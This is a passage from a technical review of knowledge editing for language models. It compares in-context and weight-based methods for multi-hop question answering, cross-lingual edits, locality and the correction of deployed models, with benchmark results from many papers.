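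*Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Guo, Sun and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents another way of planning the steps, because one wrong answer early in a chain leads to errors in every later step. Its method, Tree of Editing, has the model propose up to three sub-questions at each point, scores the results and continues from the best two. It then chooses the final answer whose path has the highest average score. With Llama-3-8B, it answered 53.1% of MQuAKE-CF questions correctly, compared with 30.4% for MeLLo. On reworded questions with more surrounding text, its accuracy fell to 27.9%.

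*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searches a graph of facts instead of a list of edits. It collects facts within a few steps of each edit from an external knowledge graph, adds related facts that the model can recall, and has a language model write rules for which facts to update or remove. A small planner, trained to imitate a larger model such as GPT-4o, splits the question into steps that the system can look up in the graph. With Llama-3.1-8B, EchoEdit scored 68.6% on MQuAKE-CF, against 11.6% for MeLLo. Its score fell to 56.5% without the planner and to 32.8% without the graph.

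However, besides finding edits, the graph may supply unedited facts that other systems have to get from the model's memory, because EchoEdit appears to draw it from Wikidata, which is also the source of MQuAKE's chains. Wang and colleagues removed this advantage from RAE, another graph-based system, before comparing it with their own system. EchoEdit's 89.4% on MQuAKE-T, whose edits are real-world changes, is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that an unedited Qwen-2.5-7B already scored 60.8% on that dataset's two-hop questions, probably because its training data included many of the changes.

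Scores from different papers aren't comparable, even for the same method and model. With GPT-4o-mini, MeLLo scored 11.0% in tests by Wang and colleagues, 17.2% in tests by Liu and colleagues, and 43.2% in tests by Guo and colleagues. But each group found large gains over MeLLo on its own questions, so better planning and retrieval have clearly reduced this failure. The effect of better models is less clear. Tree of Editing improved from 54.1% with GPT-4o-mini to 60.8% with GPT-4o, while IRAKE did worse with GPT-4o-mini than with Llama-3-8B. The strongest model in any of these comparisons was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so a current model would probably split the questions better.

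### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Even with the right edit in the prompt, a model can give the answer it learned in training. Current models rarely do this on simple questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, each preceded by a sentence giving a different answer. In a second test, the conversation already contained the model's own answer when the user supplied the sentence and said that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the answer in the sentence.

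| Model | Sentence alone | After the model's own answer | After its own answer, best-known third of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% |

The models knew only 40% to 62% of the answers beforehand, so the sentence often replaced a wrong answer. But Claude and GPT-5.5 followed a lone sentence about a well-known subject almost as often.

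The second test resembles MeLLo's procedure, in which the model drafts its own answer before it sees the edit. That step is meant to detect conflicts, but it may also make the model less likely to accept the new fact. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Instructions had the largest effect. When instructed to use only the document, all five models almost always followed it. When told that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6% of the time and Claude 8%, but DeepSeek followed it 71% of the time. This fits He and colleagues' finding that a reasoning model accepted a fact more often when it was presented as an "updated fact" than when the model was told to imagine it.

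*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time, and that whether a fact changes predicts this resistance better than its popularity does. If this holds, in-context editing is weakest on the facts that people most need to update. Jeripity Venkata found no link between resistance and how often editors had revised a subject's Wikidata entry, but the questions in that study were mostly about films and books, whose details seldom change.

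Reasoning from unfamiliar text is harder than repeating a fact from it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, then asked nine models the same kinds of questions about both versions. On reasoning questions whose answers had changed, every model scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, which fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

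Longer reasoning didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B's gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning effort and 4.4 at the highest. The version of OLMo-3-7B trained to write out its reasoning did better than the ordinary version on both kinds of text, but its gap was larger.

Across the nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the answer in the original article. So the models weren't simply falling back on memory, and the cause of most errors is unclear. In a further test, closer to ordinary editing, Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the details. Accuracy fell until about half the details were new, then partly recovered. They attribute the dip to new claims about familiar names, which edits also contain.

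Better models and clear instructions have almost eliminated the problem for single facts, but it still slightly reduces even a strong model's performance on reasoning.

### Edits that change unrelated answers

A retriever can also return an edit that has nothing to do with the question. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the home country of the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model's draft answer is Mozart, but the search returns a fact about the author of *The Little Prince*. The model wrongly treats the two as contradictory, switches to Saint-Exupéry and answers "France". (The play's author, Beaumarchais, was also French, so the mistake happens to produce a defensible answer.)

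Tree of Editing detects conflicts with a small classifier that judges whether one sentence supports, contradicts or is unrelated to another. The classifier was correct 92.0% of the time, compared with 78.5% for Llama-3-8B. Using it instead of Llama raised accuracy on MQuAKE-CF from 38.1% to 53.1% and cut the time per decision from 4.25 seconds to 0.09. GPT-4o-mini was correct 91.5% of the time, so a better general model also fixes most of the problem, though more slowly.

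Guo and colleagues also tested questions that no edit should affect, using the DUNE dataset.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 65.2% | 64.4% |
| MeLLo | 15.0% | 38.5% |
| PokeMQA | 36.7% | 30.2% |
| Tree of Editing | 61.4% | 63.1% |

The larger model made MeLLo less damaging but not PokeMQA. Tree of Editing came within four points of the unedited model in both cases.

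Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CLICKER*, set a harder test by writing ten questions for each edit about the same relation but a different subject. For example, if an edit makes Indonesian the official language of the United Nations, the answer about South Africa's official language should stay the same. Their system, CLICKER, adds an edit and worked examples to the prompt only if its retriever classifies the edit as relevant. With English edits, Chinese questions and Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 98.0% on locality. When they added the examples to every prompt, the score fell to 0.1%. With the retriever from ReMaKE, an earlier system, the score was 15.3%.

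The 0.1% figure probably exaggerates the harm. CLICKER's score of nearly 100% would be hard to explain unless the test required answers to match the model's earlier ones exactly. If it did, an answer that gave the same fact in different words would count as a failure, and examples in the prompt tend to change the wording. CLICKER can score this high because, when its retriever finds no relevant edit, the model receives only the question and answers as it did before. Its score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the retriever can reject edits that look similar but don't apply.

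Better retrieval has greatly reduced interference on single facts. Questions that need several edits are harder, because the system can't just add one fact or none. *Reason-KE++* (2025) argues that multi-hop methods often fail to account for irrelevant facts among the edits they receive. A graph can also spread an edit too far. In EchoEdit's worked example, changing Barack Obama's birthplace from Kenya to Hawaii also makes him an American citizen. That inference is correct for Hawaii, but many countries don't grant citizenship to everyone born there.

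### When a new fact disrupts the reasoning

Wang and colleagues argue that a new fact can also make a model lose track of how to answer the question. One of their example questions is about the occupation of the chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The edits make Regina Ip the chairperson and change her occupation to basketball player. PokeMQA found both facts and reached "basketball player", but the model then added that the chairperson was actually Mahmoud Abbas. On the iOS question, the model reached "Chiavari", then generated a question about whether Chiavari was the capital of South Korea and never gave a final answer.

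To measure this, they took 300 MQuAKE questions and ran Llama-3.1-8B with several methods before and after the edits. For the retrieval systems, the "before" condition used a store containing the original facts. GPT-4o-mini listed the relation used at each step of the reasoning, which for the iOS question should be developer, CEO, citizenship and capital. The facts change after the edits, but this list shouldn't. For lists $R_1$ and $R_2$ with $n$ and $m$ steps, the similarity is

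$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,m)} \operatorname{sim}(r_{1i}, r_{2i})}{\max(n,m)}$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ compares the meanings of the two relations at step $i$. If the model stopped after the CEO, the score would be 0.5, because two of the four steps would be missing.

| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Similarity of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT (weight editing) | 61.0% | 3.7% | 0.29 |
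| MeLLo | 55.0% | 6.0% | 0.34 |
| PokeMQA | 69.7% | 13.3% | 0.63 |
| EditCoT | 61.0% | 25.0% | 0.61 |
| DecKER | 58.0% | 47.3% | 1.00 |

(EditCoT has the model write out its reasoning and then revise it to fit the edits. DecKER is Wang and colleagues' own method.)

The existing methods lost most of their accuracy, and those that kept more of the original reasoning generally did better. But disrupted reasoning can't explain all of the loss, because DecKER, which is designed to keep the same plan before and after the edits, still lost almost 11 points. A failed search did little harm before the edits, because the model usually knew the original fact, but afterwards it produced an outdated answer.

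DecKER has the model plan the whole chain before it sees any edits, with a blank for each unknown item and a note of what type of thing belongs there. For the iOS question, the plan starts with "The developer of iOS 9 is" and a blank for a company. DecKER then fills the blanks in order:

1. It searches the store using the current step and the most recently filled name.
2. It checks whether the best match scores above 1.5 and beats the second-best by more than 0.1. If only one of these is true, the language model decides whether the edit applies.
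3. It fills the blank from the edit if one applies. Otherwise, the model fills it from memory, guided by the type.

On the full set of 3,000 MQuAKE-CF questions, DecKER scored 57.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 36.0% for EditCoT and 11.0% for MeLLo. RAE came close at 54.3% but took more than 24 seconds per question. Drawing up six plans and choosing among the results raised DecKER's score from 42.1% to 49.8% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 59.0% with Llama.

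A larger model didn't solve the problem by itself. With Qwen2.5-14B, MeLLo scored 1.2% and PokeMQA 2.3%, both lower than with the smaller Llama. PokeMQA reached 51.3% with GPT-4o-mini on a set of 300 questions, where DecKER scored 69.7%. The choice of model matters, but separating the plan from the new facts helped with every model tested.

DecKER hides the edits during planning so that they can't disrupt the plan, whereas IRAKE checks them first so that the plan will match what is in the store. If DecKER's plan began with "The First Lady of the United States is", it could still miss an edit about the president. IRAKE may avoid both problems by using the edit's question without its answer, but neither paper compares the two systems.

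### Edits in one language, questions in another

A company might store its corrections in English and receive questions in Japanese. Jiang and colleagues built CLICKER for such cases. They trained its retriever to match questions and edits across languages and to return nothing if no edit applies. If the retriever finds a relevant edit, the prompt includes worked examples in both languages. A final step puts the answer into the language of the question.

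The test covered 200 edits per language in German, French, Japanese and Chinese, each paired with English in both directions. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact directly.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, edits in English | Qwen2.5-7B, questions in English | GPT-4o-mini, edits in English | GPT-4o-mini, questions in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 33.8% | 39.0% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
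| ReMaKE | 82.0% | 75.4% | 84.6% | 76.0% |
| CLICKER | 84.5% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 94.9% |

With Qwen, CLICKER had only a small lead over ReMaKE when the edits were in English. With GPT-4o-mini, its lead was about 10 points for English edits and 19 for English questions. Some of the remaining errors involve the language of the answer rather than the fact. Without the final step, Qwen's accuracy on English questions about Chinese edits fell from 82.5% to 77.5%. Qwen also did worse with Japanese than with Chinese, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its training data.

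Better retrieval and better models have therefore both helped, at least for widely used languages and a store of fewer than 1,000 edits. But all the test questions ask for the edited fact itself, sometimes reworded. If an English edit in the store changed Watts Humphrey's university to the University of Michigan, these tests would show whether a Chinese question about his university gets that answer, but not whether a question about the city his university is in gets "Ann Arbor".

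## Training that makes a new fact usable

Weight edits can carry through to a fact's consequences. Several newer methods change a model's parameters, as ROME and AlphaEdit do, but train on questions that use the new fact as well as on the fact itself. On some tests, the best of them perform almost as well as a model that has the fact in its prompt. Much of the gap between weight editing and prompting therefore seems to come from how editors write facts into weights, rather than from storing facts in weights. It is less clear whether these methods make a fact usable in general or mostly teach the model the particular consequences it was trained on.

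### Training the editor on consequences

The cleanest evidence comes from a change to MEND, whose second network learns to make edits that carry over to paraphrases. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, trained it on questions about consequences instead:

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p_{\tilde{\theta}}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ are the weights after the edit, and $q_i$ is one of $P$ questions that depend on the new fact, with answer $a_i$. The second network needs such questions only during its own training. Afterwards, it can make a new edit from just a text that states the fact.

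Liu and colleagues first tested this on RippleEdits with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In 46% of the questions whose answers should change, the right answer appears in the text of the edit, so a model can succeed by repeating it. Fine-tuning all the weights raised accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, but lowered it from 9.2% to 7.8% on the questions whose answers don't appear in the edit. On that second group, PropMEND reached 22.4%, the same as putting the fact in the prompt, while MEMIT reached 12.7%.

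These scores are low partly because the model lacked many of the second facts. Liu and colleagues therefore built a dataset, Controlled RippleEdit, around well-known entities. Each edit describes an invented person or company, such as Adam Jacobson, who was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The questions are about facts such as the currency of the country where he was born, so the new object is always the bridge entity. The table gives accuracy with Qwen-2.5-1.5B. "Familiar" means that the second network was trained on the same real entities or the same second relations, though with other invented subjects.

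| Method | Both familiar | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 12.0% | 9.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger network and more data | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |
| Fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

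In a smaller version of PropMEND, switching the training questions back from consequences to paraphrases cut accuracy in the first column from 56.7% to 10.6%, close to the unedited model, even though the network edited the same layers of the same model in both cases. So at least here, the weights could hold a usable fact, and training on paraphrases, the usual objective, was the reason they didn't. Layer depth also mattered, since editing only the top five layers gave 41.2%.

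The last column is much less encouraging. When both the entity and the relation were new, PropMEND was 34 points behind the prompt, and the larger version did no better. The network may have learned to write particular consequences into the model, such as a link between the invented person and the dollar, more than to make the fact available for any purpose. PropMEND is also as large as the model it edits. Liu and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and in their preliminary tests it tended to worsen longer answers.

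### Puzzles that use the new fact

CaKE needs no second network, but requires new training questions for every edit. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, designed these questions to make a model use the fact at both steps of a two-hop question. For an edit that makes someone a Japanese citizen, the training text includes paraphrases of the fact and two kinds of puzzle:

- Three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the question asks for the country of citizenship of the person in green. The model has to work out who that is before it can use the edit.
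- A book about countries mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the question asks which page shows the person's country of citizenship. Here Japan is the bridge entity.

The puzzles use arbitrary colours and page numbers so that the training data contains no real facts that a test might ask about. Another language model makes the puzzles by filling in templates, and the edited model then learns from them through ordinary fine-tuning, with matrices added to every layer (LoRA).

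The table uses MQuAKE-CF to compare CaKE with LoRA fine-tuning on the bare facts. The "single steps" columns show how often the model answered the separate questions in each chain.

| Model | LoRA, single steps | LoRA, multi-hop | CaKE, single steps | CaKE, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 24.9% | 90.6% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.0% | 27.6% | 90.6% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93.1% | 53.2% | 93.5% | 65.4% |

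CaKE more than doubled multi-hop accuracy on the two smaller models, but the smaller LoRA models had not learned many of the facts. The 12-point gain on the 70-billion-parameter model is a better estimate of what the puzzles add, because both methods taught that model the single steps equally well.

Shi also compared CaKE with a version of fine-tuning that taught the models nearly every fact. Against that version, CaKE led by 4 to 7 points on MQuAKE's two-hop cases but had no consistent lead on questions where the new object is only the bridge entity. The book puzzle may be too easy to help with these questions. Its text contains both "Japan" and the page number, so a model can solve it by matching names in the prompt, without retrieving stored facts about Japan, such as its capital.

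### Learning from a model that has the fact in its prompt

Context distillation turns the advantage of in-context editing into a training signal. A "teacher" answers questions with some extra text in its prompt. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, learns to answer in the same way without the text. If $c$ is the text, $q$ a question and $r$ a response, training minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(r \mid c, q)\,\|\,p_{\theta'}(r \mid q)\big)$$

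where $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta'$ are the student's. In practice, the teacher writes a response and the student has to match its probabilities at each token:

$$\sum_t \sum_v p_\theta(v \mid c, q, r_{<t})\, \log \frac{p_\theta(v \mid c, q, r_{<t})}{p_{\theta'}(v \mid q, r_{<t})}$$

Here $v$ runs over the possible tokens at position $t$. Suppose the question is where Watts Humphrey lived as a student, and treat each city as one token. The teacher, which has the new fact in its prompt, assigns a probability of 0.9 to Ann Arbor and 0.1 to Detroit. The student assigns 0.7 to Dublin, 0.2 to Ann Arbor and 0.1 to Detroit. The divergence is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.1)$, or about 1.35, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead keep pushing the student's probability for Ann Arbor towards 1, which makes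 overfitting more likely.

What the student learns depends on the questions used in training. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used distillation for editing in *In-Context Editing*. Their method, ICE (different from Cohen and colleagues' prompt-only baseline of the same name), puts the new fact in the prompt, followed by a direct question and its answer, and has the model continue the text. It then removes the fact and trains the model on the remaining text. The model practises stating the fact, but not using it to answer a different question.

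### News stories and self-made questions

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, changed both the text and the questions. Their method has three steps:

1. Gemini 3 writes a short news story about each new fact, with a publication, a date and an account of how the change came about. One story has Google's parent company restructuring and moving its headquarters to New York. If the fact concerns an invented person, Gemini also writes a biography that mentions real universities and employers.
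2. The unedited model lists related facts that it already knows and combines them with the new one into multi-hop questions. After an edit that makes the invented Eleanor Sterling the British prime minister, one question asks who leads the country where Stonehenge is. Another asks for the city of the university where she took her degree. A filter removes questions that don't need the new fact.
3. The same model answers these questions with the story in its prompt, and the student learns to match its answers. The student's own prompt leaves out the story 90% of the time.

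All the edits in a dataset go into one set of added weights. The student learns either from the final answers alone or from the teacher's written reasoning as well.

To test realistic updates, Gao and colleagues built FictBio from MQuAKE-T. It has 38 new facts, mostly about heads of government and company chiefs, with invented people in place of the real ones so that the models can't already know about them. They also used 341 counterfactual edits from MQuAKE-CF, after removing those they judged most implausible, such as moving a country to another continent. In both datasets, they kept only chains that the unedited models could answer with the old facts. The table gives portability for Qwen3-32B, with and without written reasoning at test time. "Distillation" means training on the stories with their method's loss.

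| Method | FictBio, no reasoning | FictBio, reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, no reasoning | MQuAKE-CF, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 3.6% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| ICE (training method of Qi and colleagues) | 68.7% | 50.5% | 18.0% | 22.0% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 86.5% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 27.1% |
| Distillation, direct questions, answers only | 88.7% | 92.0% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Distillation, multi-hop questions, answers only | 93.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 43.6% |
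| Distillation, multi-hop questions, reasoning traces | – | 89.8% | – | 83.0% |

On FictBio, AlphaEdit taught the model 96.5% of the new facts, but the model answered only 4.3% of the questions that depend on them. This gap may overstate how badly weight editing fails, because most of the questions ask for the new object itself, such as the head of government of Konishi Yukinaga's country. That question names a samurai instead of Japan, so the model needs the edited fact only in the second step, and edits to early layers fail in such cases. Plain fine-tuning reached 86.5%, 7 points below the full method.

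MQuAKE-CF is a better test because its questions need up to four edited facts. Fine-tuning taught the model all the new facts but reached only 23.7% portability. Distillation reached 36.0% with direct questions and 89.0% with multi-hop questions. Both distillation versions used the same stories, teacher and loss, so the 53-point difference must come from the questions. The multi-hop version also did less damage, with a locality score of 83.3% compared with 61.2%.

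Some of the gain may come from practising the answers that the test requires. The model writes about 30 questions for each MQuAKE-CF edit. For an edit that makes Martin Luther King Jr. a citizen of Vietnam, the questions cover his country's capital, currency and official language, and MQuAKE's own chains often include capitals and languages too. Gao and colleagues reworded the test questions to check that the method doesn't depend on their form, and accuracy hardly changed, but the reworded questions still tested the same consequences.

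A set of 32 FictBio questions requires combining two or three new facts. One asks who runs the city where the developer of Android has its headquarters, after edits to both Google's location and New York's mayor. With written reasoning, the answers-only version got 99.0% of these right and fine-tuning got 37.5%. When the edits arrived in five successive batches instead of all together, the model could still use each fact but was much worse at combining them. The method's score on these questions fell to 54.2%, while its accuracy on the ordinary FictBio questions stayed above 93%.

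### Edits that survive written reasoning

When the model wrote out its reasoning, AlphaEdit's edit success on FictBio fell from 96.5% to 17.5%. The model usually failed to give the new fact even when asked for it directly. He and colleagues had found the same failure in a smaller reasoning model.

Distillation on final answers solved this for FictBio but not for MQuAKE-CF, where portability fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when the model wrote out its reasoning. For example, after an edit that made Swedish the official language of Japan, the model recalled the edit, wrote that "in reality" the language is Japanese, and answered "Japanese". Portability fell less for Llama-3.1-70B, which writes much shorter reasoning, from 84.8% to 78.3%.

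Training on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers raised Qwen's score to 83.0%, presumably because the student learned to reason from the new fact to its consequences. On FictBio, the same change lowered accuracy on questions that combine several facts from 99.0% to 58.3%. Gao and colleagues found that the student sometimes repeated irrelevant pieces of the teacher's reasoning. When asked who leads the country the band The Fireballs came from, it correctly identified the United States, but then repeated details from a training story about the Dominican Republic and named that country's president. Someone using the method would therefore have to decide in advance whether an edit is plausible enough to train on answers alone.

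The stories matter most when the model writes out its reasoning. The next table compares them with bare statements of the same facts on multi-hop questions, using Qwen3-32B.

| Training and test | FictBio, stories | FictBio, bare facts | MQuAKE-CF, stories | MQuAKE-CF, bare facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no written reasoning | 93.8% | 95.2% | 89.0% | 77.0% |
| Answers only, written reasoning | 94.4% | 81.7% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
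| Reasoning traces, written reasoning | 89.8% | 0.7% | 83.0% | 4.0% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that stories always help, but on FictBio without written reasoning, bare facts did slightly better. (The teacher still had the biographies of the invented people in that test, so it had more than a single sentence to work from.)

The near-zero scores in the last row come from the teacher's reasoning. When the teacher is given only a bare fact, its reasoning often includes doubts such as "That's probably a fictional scenario", and it then uses the fact because the prompt requires it to. A student trained to imitate this reasoning learns to treat the fact as something a user has supplied for one question. At test time no user supplies it, so the student goes back to the old answer.

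Another way to make an edit survive is to train on text the edited model writes itself. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a round of reinforcement learning after the edit, which rewards the model's freely written answers partly for ending with the new fact. With Llama-3-8B on ZsRE, this raised edit success from 18.7% to 50.4% for AlphaEdit and from 16.6% to 62.9% for a form of fine-tuning. The same training raised an unedited model's success only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the first edit had stored many facts that the model then failed to state. These figures are for direct questions and don't show whether the extra round also helps with consequences.

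### How close training comes to the prompt

Gao and colleagues compared their method with RippleCoT (2024), an in-context method that retrieves relevant edits and adds worked examples with written reasoning. They also tested oracle context. The table again shows results for Qwen3-32B with written reasoning.

| Method | FictBio, portability | FictBio, several new facts | MQuAKE-CF, portability | MQuAKE-CF, reworded | MQuAKE-CF, locality |
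|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle context | 97.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% | 91.2% | 89.8% |
| RippleCoT, oracle context | 92.0% | 97.9% | 91.0% | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| RippleCoT | 93.8% | 90.6% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 84.1% |
| Gao and colleagues | 94.4% | 99.0% | 83.0% | 82.8% | 87.1% |

The trained model was within about 3 points of oracle context on FictBio and 11 on MQuAKE-CF. Overall, it was roughly level with RippleCoT and far better than AlphaEdit. However, the last row uses whichever training method worked better on each dataset, which was answers-only training for FictBio and reasoning traces for MQuAKE-CF. RippleCoT's worked examples lowered portability on both datasets when the right edits were already in the prompt.

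Training takes more computation up front than RippleCoT but uses fewer tokens per question. RippleCoT used an average of 775 input tokens and 369 output tokens per question, compared with 32 and 287 for the trained model. Training took 0.26 GPU-hours per fact on MQuAKE-CF and 0.6 on FictBio, plus the work of generating stories and questions. The trained model therefore makes more sense for facts that many questions will depend on and that won't soon change again.

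### A reasoning problem or a writing problem

Gao and colleagues call updating a model's knowledge a reasoning problem. On this view, a model that has only learned to state a fact lacks practice in using it. Shi argues that the reasoning is intact, but that fine-tuning stores the fact as a word to output instead of an entity that the next step can look up. This would explain why replacing one hidden state restored many of the lost answers.

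Shi also tried a form of self-distillation based on the method of Gao and colleagues. On questions where the new object is only the bridge entity, it scored 34% to 38%, 4 to 8 points above fine-tuning. The gain is small, and the score is well below the 89.0% that Gao and colleagues reported for their method, but the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Gao and colleagues | Shi's version |
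|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Added weights | One set for all edits, rank 128 | A separate set for each edit, rank 8 |
| New information | News story | Bare sentence |
| Practice questions per fact | About 30 on MQuAKE-CF, 58 on FictBio | About five |
| Chains tested | Only those the models could answer before the edit | All, including those the models had failed before the edit |
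| Right answer | The new object in most of FictBio, mixed in MQuAKE-CF | Never the new object |

The choice of chains explains only a little of the difference. In Shi's tests, models trained with self-distillation still got only 42% to 45% of the chains right, even among those they had answered correctly with their original facts.

Model size probably also explains part of the difference. On bridge questions, going from Qwen2.5-7B to the 14-billion-parameter version added 8 points for fine-tuning and 15 for CaKE. Shi reads this as evidence that scale doesn't solve the problem. That is fair for these sizes, but both models are less than half the size of the smaller model that Gao and colleagues used.

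The training data could matter just as much. Training on bare facts lowered the score of Gao and colleagues' method on MQuAKE-CF by 12 points, even without written reasoning. They found that halving the number of practice questions did little harm, but this still left about 15 per fact. The self-distillation result in Shi's tests is therefore good evidence about a scaled-down version of the method but weak evidence about the full one.

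FictBio contains almost no bridge questions, so it can't show that practice helps models answer them correctly, and Gao and colleagues don't report separate scores for them on MQuAKE-CF. Still, easy questions that ask for the new object can't alone explain the 89.0%, because fine-tuning does well on such questions and scored only 23.7% on the same test.

PropMEND is also relevant to the dispute because every question in Controlled RippleEdit uses the new object as a bridge. Its training rewards only correct answers, yet the larger version reached 98.5% on familiar entities and relations, so Shi's claim that training on answers merely "writes more answers" is too strong. But PropMEND's failure on unfamiliar entities and relations fits the idea that answers alone don't teach a model to treat the new object as an entity it already knows. LEGIBLE, which trains on no multi-hop questions, raised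 Qwen2.5-7B's score from 4% to 21% on the dataset's out-of-domain questions, though this result can't be compared directly with PropMEND's because the model and scoring differ.

The two explanations may be compatible, since practice could work by changing the hidden state at the bridge entity. Across 18 ways of training Qwen2.5-7B, Shi found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on bridge questions and how often that hidden state was closer to the new entity than to the old one. Nobody has reported the same measurement for the larger models that Gao and colleagues trained. It would be most informative on bridge questions about consequences that the practice questions left out. Correct answers from those models while the hidden state still resembled the old entity would count against the writing explanation, and failure on everything they hadn't practised would count against the reasoning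 explanation.

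## What this means for correcting and controlling deployed models

Most editing benchmarks insert false facts, because a model is unlikely to know them already, but people who run a deployed model usually want to replace something false with something true.

### Correcting real errors

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, built a benchmark called HalluEditBench from mistakes that models actually make. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata, dropped any whose subject and relation had more than one object, and turned the rest into questions. They asked Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B these questions and kept the ones each model got wrong. Each model made between 12,000 and 15,000 errors, and the benchmark uses about 2,000 of them per model.

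Models often score well on older datasets before anyone edits them. Llama-2-7B scored 37% on ZsRE and 47% on a set of recent changes to Wikidata. Some of this is probably partial credit for matching tokens, but these starting scores still make editing look more effective than it is. One form of fine-tuning reached nearly 100% on those datasets but corrected only about 60% of the real errors in Llama-2 and Mistral.

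The portability test used GPT-4o to extend each question into chains of two to six hops, starting from the corrected fact. For example, correcting OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki should also change the chief scientist's country of birth from Russia to Poland. After weight editing, or editing with GRACE, the models mostly did worse on these chains than before. Putting the corrected fact in the prompt, without worked examples, helped only slightly.

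This is much less favourable to prompting than the results on counterfactual benchmarks, probably because HalluEditBench, unlike RippleEdits, doesn't check that the model knows the other facts in a chain, and because it selects subjects that the model knows poorly. Long chains make this worse. If the prompt supplies the first fact and the model knows 80% of the others, it will get a six-hop question right only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

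There is also less room to improve. The unedited models answered some chains correctly despite getting the first fact wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized those answers, but a wrong first step can also lead to the right place. Their instructions to GPT-4o include a chain that runs from Amazon's founder to his spouse, her university, and that university's city, state and country. A model that named the wrong American founder could easily still answer "United States". (The same example gives MacKenzie Scott as Jeff Bezos's spouse, although they divorced in 2019. The researchers inspected GPT-4o's questions by hand, but this is a reason for some doubt about the labels.)

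The counterfactual benchmarks are better at isolating whether a model uses a new fact, while HalluEditBench better reflects what a user would notice after a correction. Someone correcting a model on an obscure subject may need to supply several facts, whichever method they use.

### Updating facts in a product

Suppose a company runs an assistant that has to know who currently leads several thousand organisations. The company could store leadership changes outside the model and retrieve them when needed, or write them into the model's weights.

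A stored fact is easy to withdraw, because the company only has to delete a sentence. It can also undo all its weight edits at once by going back to the original model. Undoing one edit among many is harder. Suppose the company makes two ROME edits, with keys $k_1$ and $k_2$ and new values $v_1$ and $v_2$, and later subtracts the first change from the matrix. It computed the second edit with the first in place, so the second subject's key now returns

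$$v_2 - p(k_1, k_2)\,(v_1 - Wk_1)$$

where $W$ is the original matrix and $p$ is the share of the first edit's change that the second key received. For unrelated subjects, $p$ is usually close to zero and the subtraction does little harm. For subjects with similar keys, it partly breaks the second edit. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) addresses this problem of reversing chosen edits while keeping the others. Earlier methods for weight edits removed them all. Giving each edit its own set of added weights would also make it removable, but the system would then have to choose which set to load for each question, which is a search problem again.

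Stores are also easier to audit. Anyone can read the entries, and the company can record a source and date for each one and log which entries the system retrieved for each answer. Weight edits can't be read this way. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* describes existing tools that detect whether a model's owner has edited a given fact, or that recover the edited relation and object from the model. These could help someone who receives a model from elsewhere. A company editing its own model can keep a log of its edits, though the log won't show which other answers an edit changed.

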